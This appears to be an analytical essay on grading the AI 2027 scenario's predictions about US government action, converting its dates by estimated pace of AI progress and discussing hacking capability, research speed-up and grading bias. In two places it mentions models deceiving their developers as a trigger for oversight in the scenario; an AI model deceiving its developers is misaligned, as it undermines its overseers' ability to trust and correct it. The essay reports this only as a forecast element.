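A pace estimate can be used to adjust the date of any event in the story:

new date = publication date + (scenario date − publication date) ÷ pace

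*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and puts OpenBrain's briefing of security officials in February 2027, 22 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would need 22 ÷ 0.65, or about 34 months, to reach the same level, which moves the briefing to February 2028. At 75%, it would need about 29 months, which moves the briefing to September 2027.

The table does the same for the later federal actions. It includes 90% because that is the top of the August range.

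| Event in *AI 2027* | Scenario date | Months after publication | At 65% | At 75% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials hear about Agent-2 | February 2027 | 22 | February 2028 | September 2027 | April 2027 |
| Officials plan to use the Defense Production Act | August 2027 | 28 | November 2028 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| Joint oversight committee | October 2027 | 30 | February 2029 | August 2028 | January 2028 |

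The AI Futures Project applies this formula to its own milestones. Assuming a pace of 75%, the predicted arrival of an AI that could replace a company's human programmers moves from the start of 2027 to the middle of that year.

When progress is slower than in *AI 2027*, the conversion moves every date in the scenario later, so a real action that came before the original date is even earlier relative to the converted one. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, 18 months before officials plan to use it in the scenario. His threat came 27 months before the converted date if progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, and 33 months before it at 65%. The government was early by either measure if his threat counts as the same kind of event, but the calculation doesn't show whether it does.

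Adjusting the scenario's dates for a slower pace changes a verdict only when an event happens after its original date. Suppose a company first briefed officials on a model like Agent-2 in June 2027. The briefing would be four months late by the original date, but three months early if the dates were adjusted to 75% of the scenario's pace.

#### The pace may change

The formula also assumes that progress will continue at the same speed. In *AI 2027*, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence takes up most of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's speed, simple division puts that leap between late 2027 and mid-2029. In February, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, preferred mid-2028 to mid-2030 because it expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. The same correction would push back the converted dates for the government.

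More recent evidence instead suggests faster progress. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. *Quickly, There’s No Time* describes a further update from the AI Futures Project, after a new METR report, as part of a wider shift towards shorter timelines. The August estimate may therefore already be too low. If real progress has fully caught up with the scenario, the original dates apply again and Agent-2's real counterpart is due in February.

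The scenario overestimated the pace of AI progress, which was a less common mistake than underestimating it. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had predicted too slow a pace, superforecasters most of all. The main exception was the heads of AI companies, who had been slightly too optimistic.

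### Hacking and research at different speeds

Mythos arrived well before its converted date. At 75% of the scenario's pace, a model with Agent-2's hacking skills would have arrived in September 2027, but Anthropic had briefed officials on Mythos by early April 2026. AI hacking skills took 12 months to reach a level that the scenario reaches after 22, so they progressed at about 180% of the scenario's pace. Using Mythos 5 instead, which Anthropic released in June and which resembles Agent-2 more closely, gives about 160%.

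AI's ability to speed up AI research has grown much more slowly than its ability to hack. In the scenario, AI is tripling the speed of OpenBrain's progress on algorithms when the company briefs the government. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI doubled the speed of programming at leading companies. Programming is only part of research, and experiments also have to wait for computing power, so AI would speed up research as a whole by less. The AI Futures Project cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that AI made researchers' labour 1.7 times as productive.

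These numbers are uncertain because nobody can observe the same company working both with and without AI. The geometric mean of answers to an April survey of Anthropic's staff suggested a fourfold speed-up in coding. METR measured speed-ups of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, but thought these were too low because enthusiastic users of AI were less willing to take part. The AI Futures Project attributed its low score for research speed-up partly to having overestimated how much AI was helping in April 2025.

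The 65% and 75% figures combine measures such as benchmark scores, company revenue, data centres and research speed-up. They are reasonable summaries of overall AI progress but poor guides to when officials will act, because officials respond to particular capabilities. The White House acted in 2026 because of AI's hacking capabilities, which were far ahead of the average.

It makes more sense to adjust each federal action's date by the pace of whatever prompts that action in the story. The February briefing is mostly a response to hacking. The joint committee's date should depend on research automation and on evidence that models deceive their developers, so there is little reason to move it earlier just because models became good at hacking sooner than expected.

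### Early hits and later misses

Of the dated federal actions in *AI 2027* that are worth checking, only the Pentagon contract falls in 2026, so graders in December 2026 can't yet mark most of them wrong. They can mark a 2027 event "ahead" if officials have already done something resembling it, but otherwise they have to mark it "not yet testable". A scorecard published now may therefore make the government storyline look better than one published in 2028, even if everybody grades honestly.

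The tracker's finding that governance was running early may reflect this bias. Graders could reduce it by writing down, for each pending event, what would count as a failure and when. For example, the joint committee prediction could count as failed if AI surpasses the best human researchers and a model shows clear signs of deceiving its developer, but a year later no federal official has a vote on the model's use.

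#### Wording that almost any policy would satisfy

*Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, sums up its government storyline by saying that the US government "wakes up in early 2027". Almost anything could confirm that. One grader could cite the briefings on Mythos, the June order on testing or even the September order that renamed AI "super intelligence". Another could say that the government still hadn't woken up, because no new binding rule for developers had followed the summer's incidents.

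The same thing happened with FutureSearch's own forecasts. In April 2026 it thought the US government would "get increasingly involved" in AI. Events since then fit that description, but Congress passing a licensing law or the president buying shares in OpenAI would have fit it too.

Kokotajlo and Lifland made a more useful prediction on the page about their wargame, a role-playing exercise based on the scenario. They thought major government intervention was unlikely before somebody built an automated research engineer. The prediction is tied to a level of capability, so slow progress can't excuse an error, but its grade still depends on what counts as "major". In June 2026, before anyone had clearly built such an engineer, a letter from the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its best public model worldwide. The prediction was wrong if that was major intervention, but it can still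 be graded right if "major" means control over training.

The first reading is stronger here, since most companies would consider it serious if the government took their main product off the market. However, the curbs were brief, and Anthropic kept control of its research. The 2025 forecasting workshop avoided this kind of dispute by defining a government-led project in advance. The predictions in *AI 2027* would be easier to grade with similar definitions.

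#### Officials who have read the forecast

People in government knew of *AI 2027* before the dates in its predictions arrived. Vance read it within weeks of its publication, and congressional staffers have taken part in the wargame. Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. By then the group had also published proposals for regulating AI in the United States. Its members were therefore trying to influence the government whose actions they were forecasting.

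Kokotajlo and Lifland hoped in April 2025 that *AI 2027* would start a conversation about how to steer towards a better future. Officials could act sooner because of a warning. They could also copy an idea from the story, such as a joint committee, which would make the scenario look more prescient than it was.

*AI 2027*'s readers in government probably had little effect on the federal actions that graders have matched to the scenario so far, because those actions can be explained without it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic grew out of contract negotiations, officials learned about Mythos from Anthropic itself, and the June curbs followed a report by Amazon's researchers. The scenario's influence on any emergency powers over frontier models would be harder to judge, because members of Congress have now heard from Kokotajlo directly.
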